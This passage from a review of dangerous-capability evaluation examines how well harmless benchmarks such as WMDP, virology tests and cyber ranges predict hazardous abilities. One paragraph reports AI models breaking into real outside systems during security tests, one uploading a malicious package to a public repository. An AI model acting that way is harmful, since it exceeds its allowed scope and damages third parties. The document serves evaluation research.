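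The general factor in models may also differ from the one in people. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests, including picture puzzles and a card-sorting task, and compared ten models with small groups of people. Unlike people, models usually did worse when the material came as images instead of text. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on the same versions of the tests as people did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that scores on two tasks correlate in models because they correlate in people.

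### Predicting results on a new task

To test how well benchmark scores predict a new result, Zhu left out one of four benchmarks based on professional or multistep work and predicted each model's score on it from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 scores explained 77 percent of the variation. Describing each model with three factors raised this to 81 percent.

Those predictions are good, but the simple average still had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score half a standard deviation below a danger threshold has about a 15 percent chance of scoring above it. Predicting performance on a hazardous task from harmless ones would probably be harder, because the 11 predictors here included similar benchmarks from the same leaderboard.

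Another approach is to describe the task as well as the model. Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated test questions on 18 scales, each for a different demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Comparing a model's abilities with a new question's demands predicts whether the model will succeed. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method can link a failure to a specific weakness, which a single overall score cannot do. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two models from 2024, the predictions were right about 88 percent of the time.

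This could be useful for hazardous tasks, since experts can rate a task's demands without anyone attempting it. Suppose the target requires moderate reasoning and very advanced chemistry. A model with strong reasoning but weak chemistry might have the same average score as one with the opposite profile, but only the second would be a concern. The method still needs a test for each important demand. If success depends on narrow knowledge that no scale covers, two models with identical profiles could differ completely on the target.

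### A test of hazardous knowledge

The best-known stand-in for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge related to hazardous work but leave out the most sensitive information. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) compare many of the questions to those in a science quiz.

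In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely WMDP scores follow general ability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on WMDP. For most of the models, they also used estimates of *training compute*, the amount of calculation that went into training.

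| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper reports these figures as negative because it scores WMDP so that less hazardous knowledge counts as safer. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at an average of 0.68. A single benchmark usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single benchmark, so WMDP may not measure general ability any better than the others do. But an evaluator in 2024 could have predicted most of a model's WMDP score from its ordinary benchmark results, without asking it about weapons.

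These correlations are between two harmless measurements, so they don't show how well either one predicts success at a hazardous task. If general capability correlates with WMDP at 0.88, and WMDP correlates with a hazardous ability at 0.7, the correlation between general capability and the hazardous ability could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.96.

The biology questions are now nearly too easy for newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every model it covered beat the human expert baseline of 60.5 percent. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models, with margins of error of about 2 points in biology and 4 in chemistry.

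| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 percent | 76.5 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 percent | 73.3 percent |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 percent | 65.9 percent |
| Code World Model | 78.1 percent | 64.6 percent |

The four models rank in the same order in both subjects. This is consistent with a common factor, but a sample of four is weak evidence. The top two models are nearly tied in biology, so their scores no longer show which of them knows more.

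Ho and Berg think a low score on tests like WMDP is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. Their view of high scores is widely accepted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability. Ho and Berg's view of low scores assumes that dangerous models rarely score low. That is reasonable for a general chat model, which could hardly give expert advice on a subject while failing basic questions about it. But general chat models now pass, so WMDP can no longer support an argument that they lack dangerous abilities.

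### Why correlations shrink among similar models

In the school example, height predicts reading across all ages, but it predicts very little within a single class, where the children are nearly the same age. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The models in *Safetywashing* ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which has more than a hundred billion. Almost any test would rank those two correctly. An evaluator usually must answer a harder question, such as whether this year's model can do something that last year's could not.

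If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of analogue scores in the narrower group divided by their spread among all models, the correlation within the narrower group is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.3, the top of the fraction is 0.27. The bottom is √(0.19 + 0.073), or about 0.51, which gives a correlation of 0.53. The unexplained differences between models are as large as before, but the analogue accounts for much less variation.

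| Correlation across all models | With half the spread | With 0.3 times the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Under the same assumptions as in the job example, the miss rate is 14 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 32 percent at 0.53. WMDP's biology correlation of 0.88 would fall, by the formula, to about 0.48 in a group with 0.3 times the spread. This estimate is approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, whereas *Safetywashing* correlated ranks.

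Real benchmarks show similar drops. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark correlated with estimated capability at only 0.21 among models of similar ability. Krakauer found that the main dimension explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among four models released after September 2024. The later group is small enough that the drop may be due to chance. Epoch AI makes the same point about release dates. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

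Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The share of the common variation along the main dimension fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error included no fall at all. Subtracting the effect of date also removes some real improvement, because newer models really are better. An evaluator comparing a new model with an old one wants to keep that difference, but can't rely on it when both models were released in the same month.

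Selecting a different group of models can reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao compared MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 across 188 better-known ones. Range restriction can't explain the change of sign, since its formula only moves a correlation toward zero. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the mix of model sizes. But the correlation among the 188 models remained negative after they adjusted for size, so differences in how developers trained these models may also have contributed.

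Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe. The share of safe cases that models judged correctly correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across twenty.

### Shared developers and training data

Correlations between benchmarks also reflect how companies build models. People who take a mental test have mostly grown up separately, whereas AI models come from a few developers and learn from much of the same text. Krakauer points out that this can produce positive correlations even if the tasks share no underlying ability. Developers also choose which benchmarks to improve on. Many entries in these analyses are versions of one another, so 26 models provide less evidence than 26 unrelated people would.

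Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two reasons one dimension might dominate. In the "deep" case, a single ability underlies success at many tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Both cases would produce much the same benchmark scores.

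Epoch AI found a general dimension that accounted for about half the variation in scores, and a smaller second one with borderline statistical support. Models scored high on the second dimension if they were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic had put much of its effort into coding agents.

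The difference matters for hazardous tasks. If the correlation is deep, a model that is weak at the analogue should also be weak at the target, however its developer trained it. If the correlation is contingent, scores on the two tasks rise together only while developers keep improving both. Most developers don't try to make their models better at building weapons, and some remove material about weapons from the training data, so a harmless analogue might overstate an ordinary model's hazardous ability. It might also understate the ability of a model whose developer made different choices.

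Training studies help here because they change a model's training in only one subject. The results described earlier fall between the two extremes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often raised scores in science and programming, so part of the common dimension reflects ability that these subjects share. But the gains were uneven and differed between models, and training on one subject sometimes made a model worse at another.

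### Training on the analogue itself

A correlation can also break down when someone trains a model on the test. In the equations for memory and reasoning, this would raise *M* and leave *G* unchanged. Training a model on an analogue task may raise its score without making it better at the target task, which causes false alarms.

Training can also lower the score. Li and colleagues created WMDP partly to test *unlearning*, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Their method reduced one small model's score on the biology questions from 64 percent to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58 to 57 percent. An estimate of this model's WMDP biology score based on its general ability would have been more than 30 points too high.

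If unlearning removed the hazardous knowledge, the low score is accurate and the correlation with general ability is misleading. But the training may instead have taught the model to fail questions of this type, in which case the test's miss rate rises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score does not show that the hazardous ability is completely gone, or that it will stay gone. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the WMDP score alone. They would also need to test the same knowledge with questions in forms that the unlearning did not target, and try to restore the ability with further training.

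### A model specialized in the target

An inability argument is hardest to defend for a model that has had unusual training in the target task itself. That training raises the part of the target score that the analogue does not measure. The analogue score may stay the same or even fall, as when learning mathematics made a model worse at science.

Specialized systems of this kind already exist in harmless fields. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Epoch AI notes that highly specialized models may score low on its general capability index despite being very good in their own field. Ho and Berg suggest that biological design tools, such as AlphaFold 3, may matter more than language models for the worst possible harms. These tools work with molecules instead of answering questions, so a multiple-choice test cannot measure what they can do.

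A high correlation is weak evidence about such a model, because a few exceptions hardly affect it. For example, if the scores of 99 ordinary models on an analogue and a target correlate at 0.9, adding one specialist that scores one standard deviation below average on the analogue and two above average on the target lowers the correlation only to about 0.86. That change is too small to detect in a sample as small as the 26 models in *Safetywashing*. A measured correlation of 0.88 among 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.94, even if the models are unrelated to each other.

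If the sample contains no specialists, the correlation provides no information about them. The test could catch every ordinary capable model and miss every specialist, in the same way that many children who could calculate prices and change in a market failed a school arithmetic test. The relevant miss rate is the one for models trained like the model under test.

Analogue tasks can still be informative, even though far transfer has a poor record in people. If a general model with ordinary training scores low on several different harmless tests, that is evidence that it can't do the dangerous task, and the evidence is stronger the further its scores fall below those of models known to be capable. If a model has had extra training in the target field, or someone could easily train it further, the evaluator needs to know how much that training also raises scores on the analogue. Measuring this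 requires an experiment that varies the training.

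## Checks of harmless tests against hazardous or real tasks

A model that has never seen hazardous training material should do fairly well at a hazardous task if ordinary skill is enough, but fail if the task depends on specialized knowledge. Researchers have trained models with and without such material and compared them. Others have compared results on written biology tests with results in a laboratory, and results on practice cyberattacks with results on real computer systems.

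Some of these studies compare harmless content with hazardous content, some compare a test with reality, and some compare a model working alone with a person who uses its advice. Misuse could involve all three changes at once, and none of these studies covers all three.

### Training without the hazardous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some models they filtered out material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist word list, about 8 percent of the main training text.

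They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, but first had to fix the test, because a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent right. In one new version, the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On general tests, including ordinary high-school and college biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

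A test of ordinary biology therefore could not have distinguished the filtered model from the unfiltered one. If an evaluator used it as a stand-in for a test of the specialized knowledge, both models would pass or both would fail, depending on the pass mark. The result would be wrong either for the filtered model, which lacks that knowledge, or for the unfiltered model, which has it.

Filtering had removed facts from the models, but they could still read and apply those facts when someone supplied them. On a new set of 1,000 questions, they did well if the prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A test without documents would underestimate what these models could do for a user who has the right papers, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a user could also read the papers without a model.

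The experiment compared harmless knowledge with knowledge close to a hazard, using models alone on written tests. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions mostly tested factual knowledge. A filter can remove a fact because it may appear in only a few documents, but a skill that a model learns from many kinds of text should be harder to remove.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, made the same kind of comparison with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent and caused no significant loss on harmless tests. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived was

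(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67 percent.

General science may be enough to answer some of these questions, or the filter may have left relevant documents in the training data. The filter's development suggests that the second is a real possibility. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they asked AI models to write harmful and harmless examples and used these to compare several programs for detecting harmful text. The program that did best on these examples needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a program that needed less. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, their test of the filters was also an analogue task that predicted real performance badly.

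### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse, and also tested a version trained with that material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

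According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material from both mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding tasks. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept 48 of the 57 points that the uncut version had gained over K3, or 83 percent. Much of the remaining gain may therefore come from ordinary coding skill.

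The experiment cannot show how much, for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with K3's security knowledge, which was enough to solve a third of the tasks. The cuts probably also missed some material. Maier notes that Moonshot found security content embedded in its general training data, and ordinary code collections contain many repaired flaws and discussions of how those flaws worked. A clearer test would filter the training data of a model this strong from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did with small models, and then search the remaining text for security material the filter missed.

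Anthropic cautions that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Exploiting software could be one of them, since repairing a flaw also requires understanding how the program goes wrong. This would make the ability hard for a developer to remove, but the more hacking depends on ordinary coding, the more an evaluator can learn about it from a harmless coding test.

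Even so, a coding test can give a badly wrong estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro. Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, but the odds of success show the same contrast, rising by a factor of about 1.2 on the coding test and 8.5 on the hacking test, even with the cuts. An evaluator who had seen only the coding scores would have expected a much smaller improvement in hacking.

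Moonshot's comparison covers one family of models, working alone on the company's own test. The models received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts. But the tasks involve real flaws in widely used software, so the test is much closer to a hazardous task than WMDP is.

### Biology tests on a screen

In biology, an evaluator also has to ask whether good advice leads to successful laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), solvers have to work out what went wrong in virus experiments. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and its questions are meant to have answers that nobody can simply look up. The solver has to mark every correct statement in a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Ho and Berg report that virologists averaged only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes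 a version in which 172 of the 279 questions include images, so a text-only score covers less than half of the test.

Another common test, LAB-Bench, covers routine research skills such as reading figures, working with genetic sequences and checking procedures. Ho and Berg find it less informative than VCT about biological risk. One part asks models to find errors that the designers inserted into published procedures, but a person in a laboratory could look up the correct version.

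By 2025 the best AI had outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took VCT, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They wanted to know how much of this ability novices could use. Ten people without a science background took VCT and several other written tests, sometimes with only the internet and sometimes with a choice of leading AI models as well. On VCT, they scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent.

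On some tests, however, the novices would have done better to copy the model's answer.

| Test | Novices with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 percent | 49.2 percent |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 percent | 60.5 percent |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 percent | 41.1 percent |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 percent | 21.1 percent |

The third row gives the average result for several models, and the other rows give the result for the best model. On the first two tests, novices using models did much worse than the best model did alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices sometimes trusted their own judgment when they should have trusted the model. The last row may show that people can also improve on what a model does alone, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

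In another exercise, people with programming experience worked on a long virology problem, and all of them received the scientific paper it was based on. Those with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent, which is no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues think the paper already contained most of what AI would otherwise have helped participants find.

This study compares a model alone with a person using it, but all the work took place on a screen, so the scores don't show whether the novices could have carried out the experiments they answered questions about.

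### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with biology work in a real laboratory. The research company Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without the usual safety filters.

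Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
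|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

AI did not increase the share of people who completed the core sequence. The difference in growing cells could have been due to chance in the full group, but it was statistically significant among people who attended regularly. People with AI also got further on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

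With only nine people completing the core sequence, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but the trial does not rule out a moderate one.

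The contrast with the written tests is still striking. VCT's questions describe the problem in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice and describe it without help, a difference in what Barnett and Ceci call memory demands.

The participants' records fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Two fifths of the participants with AI access never gave a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. The models also made mistakes, especially in the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Using the models more did not make people more likely to succeed at growing cells.

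These results are mainly evidence that written tests can raise false alarms. Models that had done extremely well on these tests gave novices limited help with the physical work. The trial included no models that had failed the tests, so it can't show how reassuring a low score would be.

The trial compares people using AI with people working without it, on real laboratory work with harmless content. But it is also only a stand-in for a hazardous project. The organizers made the work easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. However, Ho and Berg observe that such trials can underestimate the danger, because a determined person might work for much longer than eight weeks.

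### When experts or robots do the physical work

Much of the gap in that trial may come from the novices' limited manual skill and judgment. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a study with the company Red Queen Bio that used a harmless laboratory system. Scientists carried out experiments that GPT-5 proposed and gave it the results. The model's changes made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. That figure compares the new method with the original, so it doesn't show how much the same scientists could have improved the method without AI.

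A robot can also do the lab work in place of a novice. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three computer-based exercises on DNA assembly. Every model it covers beat the median PhD biologist on all three. Two models wrote perfect instructions for a laboratory robot in every run. Models did worse on a design exercise that had no published method, so part of their success probably came from documentation they had seen in training. The biologists also had to write code, which many found difficult, and this favored the models in the comparison.

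SecureBio then checked the robot exercise in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini. A person gave the model the instructions for the materials, photographs of the equipment and any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs, so the skill carried over in this direct comparison of a test with reality. Three runs are too few to establish a reliable success rate, since a model that succeeds only 37 percent of the time would still succeed in all three about 5 percent of the time.

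The closest comparison of harmless and hazardous content in biology comes from the research organization RAND. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose and run specialist biology software. Many models scored about 80 percent when asked which program performed a given function. All seven did worse when they had to work out which program they needed from a research scenario. Refusals caused some of the drop, because the scenarios involved some risk, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

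Lee and colleagues also had models run the same protein-design program on two proteins, a harmless fluorescent protein that biologists use as a marker and a protein from an influenza virus. The two tasks are close to isomorphs because the program and the general job are the same. Yet the models' reliability depended on the protein, and many of their failures were errors in handling data. Extra biological detail in the prompt generally helped with the fluorescent protein, but many models seemed to do worse with more detail on the viral one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best prompt for a harmless task will also be the best for the target task.

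Refusals complicate the comparison further. Leading closed models often declined tasks that involved viral proteins, or a separate filter blocked the tasks. If an evaluator counts these cases as failures, the harmless test will seem to overstate the danger. A fair comparison would use versions of the models that don't refuse, in a setting secure enough for the hazardous tasks.

### Practice attacks and real systems

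Cyber tests can contain much more of the real task, because evaluators can run real software on isolated computers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for two tests. In one, the model receives 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and tries to exploit them. In the other, it attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

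| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited fully | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored zero on the first row but completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The browser test requires the model to build an attack on heavily protected software, while the network contains weaknesses that its designers placed there. If that network were the target, an evaluator who had used only full browser exploits as the analogue would have had a miss, finding no ability in a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network.

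UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the simulation is easier than many real networks. It has no defenders who respond to an attack, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and there is always a way through. A model that succeeds there may therefore still fail against a well-defended organization. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a real attacker can look for an easier victim, while the model has to attack the network it is given.

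Evaluators have since made their simulations more realistic. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, so Moonshot's cuts had not left its model weak at cyberattacks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

A test also has to include the right part of the job. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in *discovering* them was much less clear. The browser test gives the model a known flaw, so a high score doesn't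 show that the model can find one. Similarly, solving the radiation problem after a hint doesn't show that a person would have thought of the fortress story.

The most direct check of cyber exercises against reality was accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

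In these cases, models working alone used the skills that evaluators were trying to measure, and the skills worked outside the test, so success in exercises can't be only an artifact of simplified practice systems. The cases don't show how often the skills work, because nobody has published the number of attempts. Four break-ins would be a success rate of 80 percent if there were five attempts and 0.08 percent if there were 5,000. Companies are also more likely to notice and investigate a successful break-in than a failed one.

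The incidents reveal some models that can attack real systems, so researchers could look up those models' scores on the exercises and count how many the exercises failed to identify. But the sample would be small and unrepresentative, because companies give their most demanding security tests mainly to their strongest models. Researchers may never see what a weaker model that fails the exercises can do on a real system.

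### Why cyber and laboratory biology may differ

A cyber exercise with realistic defenses leaves out less of the real task than a written biology test does. The model can carry out a cyberattack itself, using the same commands in the test as in reality, whereas somebody usually has to turn its biology advice into physical laboratory work.

Feedback is also faster on a computer. A program shows within seconds whether a command has worked, while a cell culture may take days to fail, and the cause may not be visible. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. An attacker with many possible targets might make that many tries in a day, but in a laboratory they could take months and use up scarce materials. The 92 percent figure is too high for an attacker who keeps trying the same network, because early failures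 may alert its defenders.

Filtering out documents removed much of the specialized biological knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' small models but left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its gain in hacking. If this pattern holds, harmless coding tests should reveal more about hacking than ordinary biology tests reveal about specialized virology. But the biology experiment tested facts, the cyber experiment tested a skill, and the models differed greatly in strength. A filtered biology model might also keep much of its ability to plan or troubleshoot experiments, which WMDP does not measure.

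Physical work may become less of a barrier as laboratories automate. In SecureBio's experiment, the robot followed the model's code, so the person helping did not need the manual skills that the novices at Active Site had to learn. For work that a robot can do from start to finish, a computer-based test may predict laboratory results about as well as a cyber exercise predicts an attack. Evaluators would then have less reason to dismiss high scores on biology tests as false alarms.

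## How to validate a harmless test task

Evaluators who design a harmless test task usually ask specialists whether it resembles the hazardous one. They need this advice because specialists know which steps the hazardous task requires. But specialists who call the two tasks similar are also predicting that a model that fails one will fail the other, and people have a poor record of predicting what AI models can do.

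### How well people predict what a model can do

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict its answers. Participants expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for humans, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

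Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, people chose 60 times between a human and an AI and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems, but 34 percent of participants ended up using it for everything. Among people who saw the AI as a "black box", without a name or a humanlike manner, 15 percent did so.

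Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments from people who saw a model answer one question and said how likely it was to get another right. They used these judgments to build a program that imitates people's expectations, then compared those expectations with eight models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best when mistakes did little harm. When a user needed 99 percent confidence before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched them worst, although the eight models were nearly tied. In one example, Llama-2 70B worked out which position a soccer player held after several swaps, then failed an almost identically worded question about a teammate.

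Those were early models, and newer evidence is mixed. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that their accuracy followed human ratings of difficulty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams. They used it less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which is hard to reconcile with Dreyfuss and Raux. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users carry their impression of an AI on one task over to unrelated tasks.

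Experts also make large forecasting errors. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, while people with a strong forecasting record predicted 16 percent. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

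To guard against such errors, an evaluator can have specialists forecast models' scores on several harmless pairs of tasks, and check those forecasts before relying on the specialists' judgment about a hazardous pair. This is better than assuming that experts always overestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark scores rose faster than most forecasters had expected.

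### Placing tasks in a measured space

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are instead of relying on general impressions. Researchers would rate every task on the same dimensions. The proposal's example has 18 dimensions, including complexity, knowledge of biology, the tools required, and how easily someone could detect or reverse the result. A formula would then combine two tasks' ratings into a similarity score, giving more weight to the dimensions that matter most in the field.

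Researchers would next test whether *uplift* on the analogue predicts uplift on other harmless tasks within a set range of similarity. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use a model. Researchers would extend the conclusion to a less similar target only if the analogue predicted uplift with an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, calculated on data not used to make the predictions.

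This is a proposal, and its biosecurity example uses invented numbers. The analogue and its target have a similarity of 0.78, which an invented curve converts to an 88 percent chance that the analogue is valid. On the same curve, two tasks with zero similarity would still have a 68 percent chance, so the curve needs real data before anyone can use it. The analogue and target in the example also differ most on the dimensions that describe risk. Any harmless stand-in will differ from its target on those dimensions, so researchers have to decide whether they affect performance.

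Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a measured space on harmless tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They used an AI model to rate 16,108 questions on the scales of their ADeLe method, then trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained a second program on the wording of the questions.

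The table gives the chance that a program rates a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50. The figures are averages weighted toward stronger models.

| Questions to predict | From rated demands | From wording |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Wording worked almost as well as rated demands on familiar tasks, but was useless on new benchmarks. This is a reason for caution about Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that later versions of their index could include the similarity of written task descriptions, because an analogue task changes the wording on purpose. Rated demands held up better, but they also became less reliable as tasks grew less familiar. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score for rated demands fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

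### What an R² of 0.25 leaves open

*R*² is the share of the variation in target scores that the analogue predicts. An *R*² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and the typical prediction error is

√(1 − *R*²) = √0.75 = 0.87

times the original spread of target scores. A forecaster who ignored the analogue and predicted the average for every model would have an error of 1.00 on this scale, so an analogue that just meets the threshold removes only 13 percent of the error.

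Like the example of job applicants, the last column below assumes that scores follow bell curves, that half the models are capable, and that half pass.

| *R*² | Correlation | Prediction error as a share of the spread | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 97 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 87 percent | 33 percent |
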